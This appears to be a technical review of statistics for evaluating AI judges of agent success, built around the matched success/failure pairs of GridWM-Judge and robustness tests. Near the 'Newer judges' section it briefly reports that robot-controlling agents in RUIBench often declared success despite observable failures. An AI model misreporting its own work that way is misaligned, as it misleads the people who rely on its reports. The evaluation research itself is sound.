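If a judge accepts 70 successes and rejects 60 failures in 100 hypothetical pairs, it could get both verdicts right on anywhere from 30 to 60 pairs. The number is 30 if its 30 wrong verdicts on successes and 40 wrong verdicts on failures all fall in different pairs. It is 60 if every pair with a wrongly rejected success also has a wrongly accepted failure.

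| | Both right | Both called success | Both called failure | Both wrong | Conditional discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 43% |
| Errors coincide by chance | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Errors coincide as often as possible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 86% |

Acceptance is 70% and balanced accuracy is 65% in every row. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) prove more generally that, for two accuracies $A_0$ and $A_1$, the share of pairs with both answers right can take any value from $\max(0,\ A_0+A_1-1)$ to $\min(A_0, A_1)$. Their pairs are logic puzzles in two equivalent wordings, but the proof uses only whether each answer is correct, so it also applies here.

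The judge in the bottom row has twice the paired discrimination of the one in the top row, but it is doubtful that this makes it a better judge. It responds to some difference between the rollouts in 90 of the 100 pairs, but gets 30 of those backwards.

Random verdicts can move a judge down the table by raising its paired discrimination, without making it any better at telling success from failure. The judge in the top row gives the same verdict to both rollouts in 70 pairs. If a separate coin toss decided each of those verdicts instead, the judge would on average get a quarter of the 70 pairs right, or 17.5, and another 17.5 backwards. Paired discrimination would rise from 30% to 47.5%. Acceptance and rejection would both become 65%, so balanced accuracy would not change.

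Johnson and Marasović's measure, relative consistency, compares a model's count of fully correct bundles (here, pairs) with what an equally accurate model would get if its correct answers were scattered at random. For 100 pairs and 130 correct answers, the same total as in the table, a model with 45 fully correct pairs scores 93%, which they treat as a good sign. This score is harder to interpret for a judge of task success. With 130 correct verdicts, a judge that gets 45 pairs fully right must get 15 fully wrong, and each additional fully right pair means one more fully wrong pair.

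Reports of paired discrimination should therefore include the reverse error rate. Zhang and colleagues say that reverse errors should be close to zero for a sensible judge. If a results table omits the reverse error rate and every verdict was valid, a reader can calculate it from the other three rates. With acceptance of 0.70, rejection of 0.60 and paired discrimination of 0.42, the reverse error rate is $0.42-(0.70+0.60-1)=0.12$.

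### Flags for constant verdicts

Judges that nearly always give the same answer are common enough to need a check of their own. The abstract of the earlier *GridWM-Judge*, which covered 13 models, reports that the weaker ones relied on near-constant default verdicts. Zhang and colleagues apply two flags before they interpret a judge's other scores:

- **All-fail:** acceptance is below 0.1.
- **Success-biased:** acceptance is above 0.9 and rejection is below 0.1.

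The first flag needs only one condition because low acceptance of successes is a fault in any judge. The second needs two because a good judge also accepts nearly every success.

Both flags depend on sharp cut-offs, so a single verdict can change a flag when the sample is small. With 18 pairs, a judge gets the all-fail flag if it accepts one success but not if it accepts two. For a similar reason, Jiang and Zhai chose not to report the point at which a model's score drops below a threshold. One model's curve ran so close to their threshold that a new set of puzzles would have moved the crossing about half the time.

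The flags also miss a judge that always gives the same verdict within an environment. Suppose it outputs "success" for everything from KeyCorridor and MultiRoom and "failure" for everything from RedBlueDoor. With equal numbers of pairs from each environment, acceptance is 67% and rejection is 33%, so neither flag applies. But the judge's paired discrimination is zero, because it never gives the two members of a pair different verdicts. A breakdown by environment would also reveal the pattern.

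Conditional discrimination needs a separate safeguard because a judge that rarely accepts anything can still score very well on it. A judge that accepts 3 successes out of 100 and rejects the 3 matching failures has a conditional rate of 100% but a paired discrimination rate of 3%. Zhang and colleagues leave the conditional rate undefined when the judge accepts no successes. If it accepts between one and nine, they report the rate only as a description, mark it unstable and don't use it as evidence that the judge responds to the outcome. If it accepts ten or more, they report the rate with an interval and still interpret it together with acceptance and paired discrimination.

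The minimum of ten is a count rather than a percentage, so it is easy to meet on a large test. A judge that accepts 20 out of 400 successes meets it, even though its 5% acceptance rate triggers the all-fail flag. It is therefore better to check the flags first.

### Resampling groups and environments

A rate measured on a few dozen pairs could easily have been different with other pairs. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much it would vary using a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. For example, the program draws 432 times at random from 432 groups of related rollouts, putting each group back before the next draw, so some groups appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the rate. It repeats this process 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

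The program draws whole groups because the items in a group are not independent. They are all variants or presentations of one rollout, so if the key is hard to see in that rollout's layout, it is probably hard to see in most of the group's images.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzes DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error (the usual measure of chance variation in an average) was three times as large as when he treated the questions as independent.

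A standard formula, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to comparisons between language models, gives the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

$m$ is the number of items in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. The original GridWM-Judge task with a stated goal has 486 items from 18 groups, or 27 per group. If the correlation were 0.5, the factor would be 14, and the 486 items would give about as much information as 35 independent items. If all the items in each group had the same result, they would give as much information as 18 independent items.

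The effect is often milder. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling whole contexts instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

Zhang and colleagues also resample whole environments, which usually gives a much wider interval. Suppose a judge gets every pair right in five environments and every pair wrong in four, with 48 pairs in each, so its paired discrimination is 56%. Resampling the 432 groups gives an interval of roughly 51% to 60%, because every round contains a similar mix of easy and hard environments. Resampling the nine environments gives 22% to 89%, because a round may draw mostly easy or mostly hard ones. The narrow interval is appropriate for claims about new layouts in the same nine environments, and the wide one for claims about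 grid-world tasks in general. The same pattern appears in real results, where one model with paired discrimination of 61% had an interval of 57% to 66% by group and 34% to 77% by environment.

Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the test has few environments. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) mentions a common view that reliable intervals need 30 to 50 clusters, but GridWM-Judge's expanded test has only nine or ten environment configurations, depending on the task. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that a related bootstrap for regression models tends to perform worse as clusters become fewer and less alike. The environment intervals are therefore better treated as a rough indication of how much the results depend on the choice of environments.

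The bootstrap also fails when every result is the same. If a judge gets none of 12 pairs right, every resample contains only zeros, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval is too narrow, because a judge with a true rate of 20% would get no pairs right in about 7% of such tests.

### Comparing two judges

Suppose judge A gets 45 of 100 matched pairs right and judge B gets 33 of the same 100. The pairs that both judges get right, or that neither does, can't show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others, which statisticians call discordant. Let $b$ be the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. If the judges were equally good, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one as the other. The version of the test for larger samples computes

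$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and treats the difference as statistically significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. The size of $b$ and $c$ matters as well as the gap between them:

| | Both judges right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges mostly agree | 28 | 17 | 5 | 50 | 5.50 |
| Judges often disagree | 13 | 32 | 20 | 35 | 2.33 |

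Judge A leads by 12 pairs in both rows. In the top row, 17 of 22 disagreements favour A, which would be unlikely if the judges were equally good. In the bottom row, 32 of 52 favour A, which could easily happen by chance. The same test can compare one judge under two conditions, such as two ways of laying out the frames.

When there are few discordant pairs, Zhang and colleagues switch to an exact version of McNemar's test, which computes the probability directly, as for a series of coin tosses. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that this version is too cautious. They prefer the mid-$p$ test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the mid-$p$ version in small to moderate samples. The choice can determine whether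 a result is significant at the 5% level. If seven discordant pairs favour A and one favours B, the exact test gives a probability of 0.070 and the mid-$p$ test gives 0.039.

Two sets of answers can differ on many items even when their accuracies don't differ significantly. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5-mini 1,800 puzzles in two wordings, and its accuracy was 70% on the first and 72% on the second. It got 278 puzzles right only in the first wording and 314 only in the second. McNemar's formula gives 2.07, so the difference in accuracy isn't significant, although the model was right in just one of the two wordings on a third of the puzzles. The test treats the discordant pairs as independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of several items coming from the same group.

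Testing many differences at once can also produce false positives. At the 5% level, 180 comparisons with no real effect would still produce about nine significant results. Holm's correction guards against this. With $m$ comparisons, the tester sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. For example, four comparisons with probabilities of 0.001, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.040 have limits of 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two are significant. The third is not, so the fourth is not either, even though it is below its own limit.

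The correction is strict when there are many comparisons with few items in each. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 180 comparisons between presentations, each with 18 matched items. The smallest p-value had to fall below about 0.00028. Under the exact version of McNemar's test, that requires at least 13 of the 18 verdicts to change in one direction, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and none to change in the other. The test could therefore miss a sizeable effect.

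### Unreadable answers

Judges sometimes refuse to answer, hit the length limit before giving a verdict, or write something the scoring program can't interpret. A tester can count these responses as wrong or drop the pairs that contain them.

GridWM-Judge uses two methods to score unreadable answers, and the resulting scores aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues dropped incomplete pairs when they calculated acceptance and paired discrimination for the original stated-goal task, but they counted unreadable answers as wrong in the task with a successful example and in the expanded tests. With all the frames combined in one image, Kimi K2.5 accepted 7 of 18 successes and got 5 pairs right, but only 14 of the 18 pairs had two readable verdicts. Its acceptance is 39% if unreadable answers count as wrong and 50% if the tester drops the incomplete pairs. Its paired discrimination is 28%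 by the first of these methods and 36% by the second.

The gap can be much larger for models that reason at length before they answer. Jiang and Zhai gave one such model a limit of 24,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the original wording of the puzzles, it was right on 100% of the answers it finished and 87% of all answers. Dropping unfinished answers is risky if the model tends to run out of tokens on the hardest cases, because the score then covers mostly the easier ones. Counting unfinished answers as wrong suits an operator who needs a verdict every time, but it mixes errors of judgment with format problems.

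Unreadable answers also break the identity between the two separate rates and the paired ones. A judge that never gives a readable answer has acceptance of 0 and rejection of 0. Their sum minus 1 is −1, the same value as for a judge that gets every pair backwards, but this judge has made no reverse errors. It would also get the all-fail flag, although it never output "failure". A table of paired scores should therefore include the number of unreadable answers separately for successes and failures.

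## How judges did on matched successes and failures

GridWM-Judge presents its matched pairs in two formats. In Task C, the judge reads a written goal and answers "Yes" or "No" on whether the trajectory satisfied it. In Task D, the judge instead sees a reference storyboard, which the prompt describes as a known success from the same environment, and labels a second trajectory "Success" or "Fail".

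Task D should be harder, because one example rarely shows exactly what the goal is. Suppose that in a reference from the Memory environment, the agent sees a key at the start, walks down the corridor, turns left and reaches another key. The goal could be to reach the matching object, to reach a key or to turn left. A judge that decides the goal is to turn left will accept both members of a pair in which the agent turns left each time, even if the judge reads every image correctly.

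Zhang and colleagues first tested ten models on 18 pairs in Task C, six from each of three environments, and 12 pairs in Task D, two from each of six environments. They then generated larger sets and tested two models on 442 pairs for Task C and four models on 432 pairs for Task D.

### Four judges on 432 pairs

The table shows the Task D results on the larger set. The reverse error rate follows from the other three rates.

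| Judge | Acceptance | Rejection | Paired discrimination | 95% interval by group | 95% interval by environment | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% | 56.7–66.0% | 33.5–76.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% | 27.8–36.6% | 22.6–46.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% | 6.2–11.6% | 3.7–18.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0–0% | 0–0% | 0% |

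The same rates determine how many pairs had each of the four possible results:

| Judge | Both right | Both called success | Both called failure | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 265 | 155 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 139 | 172 | 90 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 11 | 365 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 432 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these counts may include unreadable answers, which are scored as wrong here. For example, a pair counts as "both wrong" if the judge rejected the success and gave no usable answer on the failure.

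Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Fail" to most successes as well as most failures, so its 93.3% rejection rate is weak evidence that it can detect failures. It accepted 49 of the 432 successes, just enough to avoid the all-fail flag. Its conditional discrimination was 78% (38 of 49), the highest of the four judges, even though it got far fewer pairs right than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

This judge may not filter training data cleanly, even though it is strict and accepted few attempts. It failed to reject 29 of the failures, and if it answered "Success" to all of them, 37% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about seven times as many attempts, and at most 27% of them were failures.

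Gemini 3 Flash did best. It gave the two rollouts different verdicts in 267 pairs, and in 265 of those it accepted the success and rejected the failure. Almost all of its mistakes were failures it accepted as successes, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a training reward.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar paired score but made different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 98 pairs in the image-only part of an experiment whose other parts gave judges information from the simulator's true state. It got 59 pairs right (60%). It accepted only 60 of the 98 successes but rejected the matching failure in 59 of those 60 cases. Zhang and colleagues also prompted it to name the task and the goal, so its rates aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

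GPT-5.4 had no such strong leaning. It gave the two rollouts different verdicts in 170 pairs and correctly identified the successful one in 139 of those (82%), well above chance. But in the other 262 pairs, it gave both rollouts the same verdict.

Judges show similar leanings in other kinds of test, but the causes differ. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined the errors of judges that assess agents operating phone apps. Judges built on GPT models erred mostly by missing real successes, most often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot and overlooked earlier evidence that the agent had finished the task. Judges built on Qwen models erred mostly by accepting failures, because they either overlooked a condition in the task, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a parking lot, or counted a partial result as complete.

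In a test with real robots, the judge was still strict, but less so. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a system for generating robot videos, had GPT-5 judge 100 real clips, half of which humans had labeled as successes. GPT-5 rejected 90% of the failures but accepted only 66% of the successes.

### Stating the goal

Two of the judges also took the larger version of Task C, which states the goal in words.

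| Judge | Acceptance | Rejection | Paired discrimination | 95% interval by group | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 62.9% | 31.4% | 27.1–35.7% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 2.5–6.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.4 was worse at telling successes from failures in Task C, where the prompt stated the goal, than in Task D, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Youden's $J$, the share of pairs entirely right minus the share entirely wrong, was 0.15 in Task C and 0.25 in Task D. Paired discrimination was almost the same in both tasks, but GPT-5.4 got 16.3% of the pairs backwards in Task C and only 7.2% in Task D. The environments may explain this difference, because the Task C set draws on ten environment configurations and the Task D set on nine.

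Claude Sonnet 4.6 was even stricter in Task C. It accepted 19 of the 442 successes and rejected the matching failure every time. Its conditional discrimination is therefore 100%, but it still gets the all-fail flag.

### Pairs from Habitat

The Habitat experiment compares the two formats more cleanly because Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 pairs in both. The two rollouts in each pair show an indoor scene and differ in what a command does to the furniture, such as whether a drawer opens.

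| Format | Judge | Acceptance | Rejection | Paired discrimination | 95% interval by group | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated (Task C) | GPT-5.4 | 28% | 90% | 23% | 15–32% | 5% |
| Goal stated (Task C) | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 57% | 47% | 37–57% | 3% |
| Successful example (Task D) | GPT-5.4 | 58% | 52% | 16% | 9–24% | 6% |
| Successful example (Task D) | Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 21% | 20% | 12–28% | 2% |

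When a successful example replaced the stated goal, both judges accepted more successes but also many more failures. GPT-5.4's $J$ fell from 0.18 to 0.10 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.44 to 0.18. The judges may have been responding to a general resemblance between the example and the attempt, since a failed attempt can look much like the example if the only difference is a drawer. The results also fit a second explanation, that the judges couldn't tell from the example which piece of furniture mattered.

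GPT-5.4 accepted 72% of successes in the grid worlds with an example but only 28% in Habitat with a stated goal. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge will be as lenient or as strict in one setting as it was in another.

Gemini 3 Flash clearly did better than GPT-5.4 when the prompt stated the goal, but their intervals overlap heavily when the prompt gave an example. Both judges did worse on Task D in Habitat than in the grid worlds, with Gemini 3 Flash's paired discrimination falling from 61% to 20%. Habitat's images are more complex, but the failures in its pairs are also of a different kind, so the gap doesn't show how much harder 3D scenes are to judge.

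### The same verdict for both rollouts

GPT-5.4 gives the two members of a pair the same verdict more often than its overall rates would predict. In the grid-world version of Task D, it accepted 72.0% of successes and rejected 53.0% of failures. If the two verdicts in a pair were independent, it would get both right in

$$0.720 \times 0.530 = 0.382$$

or 38.2% of pairs. Its actual score was 32.2%, and even the top of the interval by group, 36.6%, is below the independent figure.

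Despite the shortfall, GPT-5.4 did better than guessing. A judge that answered "success" at random, as often as GPT-5.4 did overall, would get about 24% of pairs right and another 24% backwards. GPT-5.4 got only 7% backwards. But it gave both rollouts the same verdict in 61% of pairs, whereas independent verdicts would match in 49%. Something that the two rollouts have in common must be influencing the verdict, possibly the type of environment, the layout or the agent's route.

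The effect is stronger in Habitat. With a successful example, GPT-5.4 judged 16 of 100 pairs correctly, compared with about 30 expected if its verdicts on the two rollouts in a pair were independent. It answered "success" to both rollouts in 42 pairs and "failure" to both in 36. Its verdicts therefore varied between pairs but seldom within a pair. Features shared by both rollouts in a pair can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed, so they are surface cues for this purpose.

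In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) used a stricter test and found the same tendency in four open models. Some videos show an object hidden under one of three cups, which are then shuffled, and others show switches being flipped. The model reads two written accounts of what happened at each step, A and B, and picks the one that matches the video. The videos come in pairs with identical first and last frames, but account A is right for one video and account B for the other. To get both right, a model has to change its answer based on what happens between those frames.

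When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they got both videos right in 2% to 9% of pairs, compared with 25% for independent guesses. They scored below chance on pairs because they usually gave the same answer to both videos, whereas independent guesses would differ half the time. Their accuracy on single videos was close to chance, between 49% and 53%.

Weng and Huang then compared the scores that each model assigned to the two answers. Qwen3-VL-32B's preference for A over B shifted in the right direction between the two videos 72.5% of the time, and GLM-4.5V's did so 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with a fixed preference. The video affected these two models, but usually not enough to change the answer. The other two models showed no clear shift.

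A judge that nearly always gives the same verdict may still be responding to some of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted slightly more successes than failures in the grid worlds, which would fit a weak response to the evidence combined with a strong tendency to answer "Fail". Zhang and colleagues found that this tendency can change when the prompt asks for the answer in a different format.

A judge's performance also depends on when the failure becomes visible. Weng and Huang scored correct and incorrect accounts separately and compared the scores. In the six combinations of model and task that passed their preliminary checks, the correct account scored higher in 85–96% of comparisons when the incorrect one began with the object under the wrong cup. This fell to 46–58%, close to chance, when the incorrect account began and ended correctly and was wrong only in between.

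### The Qwen3 scores

Qwen3-32B accepted all 432 successes in Task D and rejected none of the failures. It may not have processed the visual evidence at all, because Alibaba released its Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B models as text-only. The versions that can read images have "VL" in their names, like the Qwen3-VL-32B that Weng and Huang tested. Zhang and colleagues use the names without "VL" and describe the three only as open-weight Qwen models, so it is unclear which versions they ran.

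The scores are consistent with models that read only the text of the prompt. In Task D the text is the same for every pair, so such a model would always give the same answer with randomness turned off. In the first set of 12 pairs, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B accepted every success and got no pairs right. Qwen3-32B accepted no successes in that set, although some or all of its answers may have been unreadable, and it accepted all 432 successes in the larger set.

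In Task C the text includes the goal, which differs between environments, so a text-only model could give one verdict for each environment. Zhang and colleagues tested the three Qwen3 models with two image layouts, making six combinations. The model got no pair right in any combination, and in four it accepted exactly 12 of the 18 successes. A model that answered "Yes" for two of the three environments and "No" for the third would have the same scores as those four.

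Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B also scored the same on a separate test that asks for a description of a single frame. Neither model correctly gave the agent's position or the contents of the square in front of it in any of the 144 frames. Their scores also match in MiniWorld, a simulator that shows 3D scenes from the agent's viewpoint, where all three Qwen3 models scored 50% on the simulator's version of Task D.

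This doesn't prove that the models received no images, because a model that reads images poorly and has a strong bias toward certain answers could produce much the same results. Qwen3-235B also described frames better than the two smaller models did. But the Qwen3 scores aren't good evidence about open image-reading judges, because they mainly show what constant answers score on this benchmark.

A judge's explanations can also reveal that it gives the same verdict almost every time. Mohammadi tested a small text-only judge that reported a fault in 397 of 400 support-desk runs. The judge gave only 15 different explanations for its 400 verdicts.

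### From 12 pairs to 432

On the larger set of Task D pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.3%, nearly twice GPT-5.4's score. On the first 12 pairs, it got only two right (16.7%), while GPT-5.4 got four and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three.

| Judge | 12 pairs | 95% interval by group | 432 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 8.3–58.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 0–50.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.7% | 0–41.7% | 61.3% |
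| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0–0% | 0% |

Each pair in the small set counts for 8.3 percentage points, so one or two verdicts could have changed the order of the top three judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop could also be chance, since a judge with a true rate of 8.8% would get at least three of 12 pairs right about 8% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash's rise is harder to explain by chance. If it had a 61.3% chance of getting each pair right, it would get two or fewer out of 12 only about once in 500 tests. The larger set's different mix of environments may have contributed, since Gemini 3 Flash's wide interval by environment shows that its results varied greatly between them. A technical fault may also have contributed. In the frame-description test, 114 of its 144 answers were unreadable at first, and correcting the output settings made 99% readable. It is unclear whether unreadable answers also lowered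 its score in Task D.

GPT-5.4's results changed just as sharply in Task C. It accepted one of the 18 successes in the original set, whichever way the frames were laid out, and got the all-fail flag. In the larger set it accepted 52.3%. A judge that accepts half of all successes would almost never accept just one of 18, so the two sets, or the conditions of the runs, must have differed in a way that affected its answers. The original 18 pairs came from only three environments. The flag correctly described GPT-5.4's answers on those pairs but not its behavior in general.

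More pairs from the same few environments wouldn't have corrected that mistake. Even with 432 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash's interval by environment overlaps with GPT-5.4's, so its lead might not hold in new kinds of grid world. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more secure, at 23.4 points with an interval by environment of 12.7 to 35.8.

### Newer judges

All of these judges are older than the strongest models of December 2026. A brief search that month found no matched-pair results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or anything newer. The evidence on recent judges comes from other kinds of tests.

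*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks. The judges ran as agents inside coding tools, and the best was GPT-5.5 with a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 76.0%. The successes and failures weren't matched pairs. If they had been, 80.9% would mean that GPT-5.5 judged both runs correctly in at least 61.8% of pairs, but ordinary failures may be easier or harder to detect than matched ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly accepted a run in which the agent had posted to a company-wide channel without being asked, and it rejected a correct run because of the folder where the agent had saved some files.

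Agents that run on recent models also misjudge their own attempts. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents running on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models controlled robots and decided when each task was complete. A separate scorer determined the real outcomes from the recorded trajectories, and the agents didn't see its verdicts. The agents often declared success despite observable failures. Each agent was assessing work it had just done, so these claims aren't the verdicts of an outside judge.

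Guan and colleagues examined what recent judges rely on by showing nine of them the final images of 348 simulated attempts to stack a cube or put it in a tray. An attempt counts as a failure if the gripper is still holding the cube. The researchers asked each judge for a verdict and, in separate questions, what it could see, including whether the gripper held the cube. They then estimated a weight for each reported cue, which measures how strongly the cue was associated with the verdict. A negative weight means that the judge is less likely to accept an attempt when it reports the cue. For a judge that made ideal use of the images, a reported grasp would have a weight of −0.86 in the stacking task and −0.57 in the tray task.

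Gemini 3.8 Flash had weights of −0.41 and −1.41, so it tended to reject attempts in which it reported a grasp. GPT-6 Astra's weights were −0.02 and −0.05, and Claude Fable 5.1's were 0.09 and 0.02, so reporting that the gripper still held the cube made almost no difference to those two judges' verdicts. A recent model can therefore report the fact that makes an attempt a failure and still call the attempt a success. The weights don't show how the judges reached their verdicts, because the questions about cues were separate.

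## Changing the wording, order and look of the same rollout

A judge can fail a matched pair by giving the same verdict to two different outcomes. It can also be unreliable in the opposite way, by giving two different verdicts on the same rollout when only the presentation has changed. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with the 18 groups of rollouts from the original Task C, in which the prompt states the goal. They made five kinds of change:

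| Change | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Reversed order | The same frames, starting with the last |
| Noise | The same frames with mild image noise |
| Style | The same frames with adjusted colour, contrast, brightness or sharpness |
| Framing | The same frames and goal, with an opening sentence that hints at success or failure |
| Layout | The same frames, either combined in one storyboard or as separate images |

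### What each change preserves

Changing the wording, order or look of a rollout does not affect the simulator's label, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the same facts harder to see.

Mild noise probably leaves the facts that decide success visible. Changing the style is riskier, because success in RedBlueDoor and KeyCorridor depends on the colours of doors and keys. An adjustment that made a purple key look blue would remove evidence. A tester can check for this by asking the judge, in a separate question, to name the colours in the adjusted frames.

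Layout can also affect what a judge can see. Each frame takes up only part of a combined storyboard, so a model that shrinks large images before processing them may lose small details. Separate images show the details at a larger size, but the judge has to keep track of their order.

The framing test uses three prompts with the same goal and question. The hopeful one begins, "The trajectory may show successful progress toward the task goal." The doubtful one begins, "The trajectory may contain a failure to complete the task goal." Both then instruct the judge to use only the visual evidence. The neutral prompt lacks that instruction and opens by introducing the storyboard, so it differs from the other two in more than tone. Comparing the hopeful and doubtful prompts therefore isolates the effect of tone better than comparing either with the neutral one.

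Every rollout in this test appears with all three prompts, so a warning that the attempt may have failed gives no information about whether it did. In ordinary life, such a warning is a reason to look harder, since people seldom give one without cause.

### Reversed frames

Reversing the frames is the hardest change to justify. In a reversed recording of the ring task, the ring starts on the peg and ends in the gripper, so a judge that takes this as the real order of events should answer "failure".

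The same thing happens in the grid worlds. In a successful RedBlueDoor rollout, both doors start closed, and the red one opens before the blue one. In reverse, both doors start open, and the blue one closes before the red one. A reversed MultiRoom rollout starts with the agent on the goal and ends with it several rooms away. A judge might still accept it because the agent was on the goal at some point.

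Reversal preserves the evidence if the judge can recover the true order, for example from a time printed on each frame and a sentence in the prompt explaining it. Zhang and colleagues describe the frame orders as explicitly indexed, but the prompts they print don't mention that the frames may run backwards. The agent's movement is another clue, because a MiniGrid agent can only walk forwards and in reverse appears to back away from whatever it is facing. This is easy to miss when the judge sees only a few selected frames.

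Some of the verdicts that went from right to wrong when the frames were reversed may therefore have been reasonable, given what the frames seemed to show. A better test would give the judge the reversed frames twice, once with the true order stated and once without. If stating the order restored the original verdicts, the judge had been misled about the order of events. If it didn't, the judge was relying on each frame's position in the storyboard, perhaps by treating the last frame as the outcome.

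### Measuring stability

Suppose a tester shows a judge $G$ successful rollouts, each in its original version and in $K$ altered ones. Write $\hat{y}_{g,0}$ for the verdict on the original version of rollout $g$ and $\hat{y}_{g,k}$ for the verdict on altered version $k$. Pairwise stability is the share of altered versions that get the same verdict as the original:

$$\text{pairwise stability} = \frac{1}{GK}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{g,k}=\hat{y}_{g,0}\right]$$

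The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All-versions-agree consistency is stricter, because it counts a rollout only if every version gets the same verdict:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{g,0}=\hat{y}_{g,1}=\dots=\hat{y}_{g,K}\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues call these Nuisance Stability (NS) and the Judge Consistency Rate (JCR), and define the flip rate as 1 minus the latter.

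For example, a judge sees 18 rollouts with neutral, hopeful and doubtful prompts, and four of its 36 verdicts on the hopeful and doubtful versions differ from its neutral ones. Pairwise stability is 32/36, or 89%. If the four changes fall on four different rollouts, consistency is 14/18, or 78%. If they fall on two rollouts, it is 16/18, or 89%. In general,

$$1-K(1-\text{pairwise stability}) \;\le\; \text{consistency} \;\le\; \text{pairwise stability}$$

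The lower limit falls as $K$ grows. A judge can therefore look less consistent under framing, which has two altered versions, than under reversal, which has one, even if each change affects it equally.

Neither measure shows which way the verdicts moved. For that, Zhang and colleagues define a leakage effect size based on a logistic model:

$$\log\frac{P(\hat{Y}_{g,k}=1)}{1-P(\hat{Y}_{g,k}=1)} = \beta_0+\beta_k+u_g$$

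The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a "success" verdict. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the judge's general leniency, $u_g$ accounts for some rollouts looking more successful than others, and $\beta_k$ is the shift that version $k$ causes, with the original version's shift set to zero. The effect size is the largest $|\beta_k|$. If a hopeful prompt raises the probability of "success" on a given rollout from 50% to 73%, the odds are multiplied by about 2.7 and $\beta_k$ is about 1.

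This measure can miss instability that stability scores detect. If reversal changes four of 18 verdicts from "success" to "failure" and four others from "failure" to "success", eight verdicts have changed, but the estimated shift is close to zero. The measure also tends to be too large in small samples, because it is the largest absolute value among several estimates. Zhang and colleagues define it but report no values for it.

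For layouts, they use what they call the Verdict Consistency Coefficient, the share of rollouts that get the same verdict from the combined storyboard as from separate images.

A judge that always answers "failure" gets a perfect score on pairwise stability, consistency and agreement, because its verdict never changes. The logistic model also shows no leakage, because it has no variation to estimate. GPT-5.4 came close to always answering "failure". It accepted only one of the 18 successes in each layout, and its reported agreement was 1.000. Even if it had accepted a different rollout each time, it would still have given the same verdict on 16 of the 18.

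A tester can prevent this by counting a matched pair only if the judge accepts the success and rejects the failure in every version. A judge that always gives the same verdict then scores zero, and so does one that separates successes from failures well in the original layout but gets every pair wrong in another.

### Results for noise, style and reversal

Zhang and colleagues compared 1,080 verdicts on original versions with 1,080 on altered versions for each of three changes:

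| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of verdicts affected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 59 | 75 | 12.4% | +1.5 points |
| Style | 46 | 55 | 9.4% | +0.8 points |
| Reversed order | 136 | 92 | 21.1% | −4.1 points |

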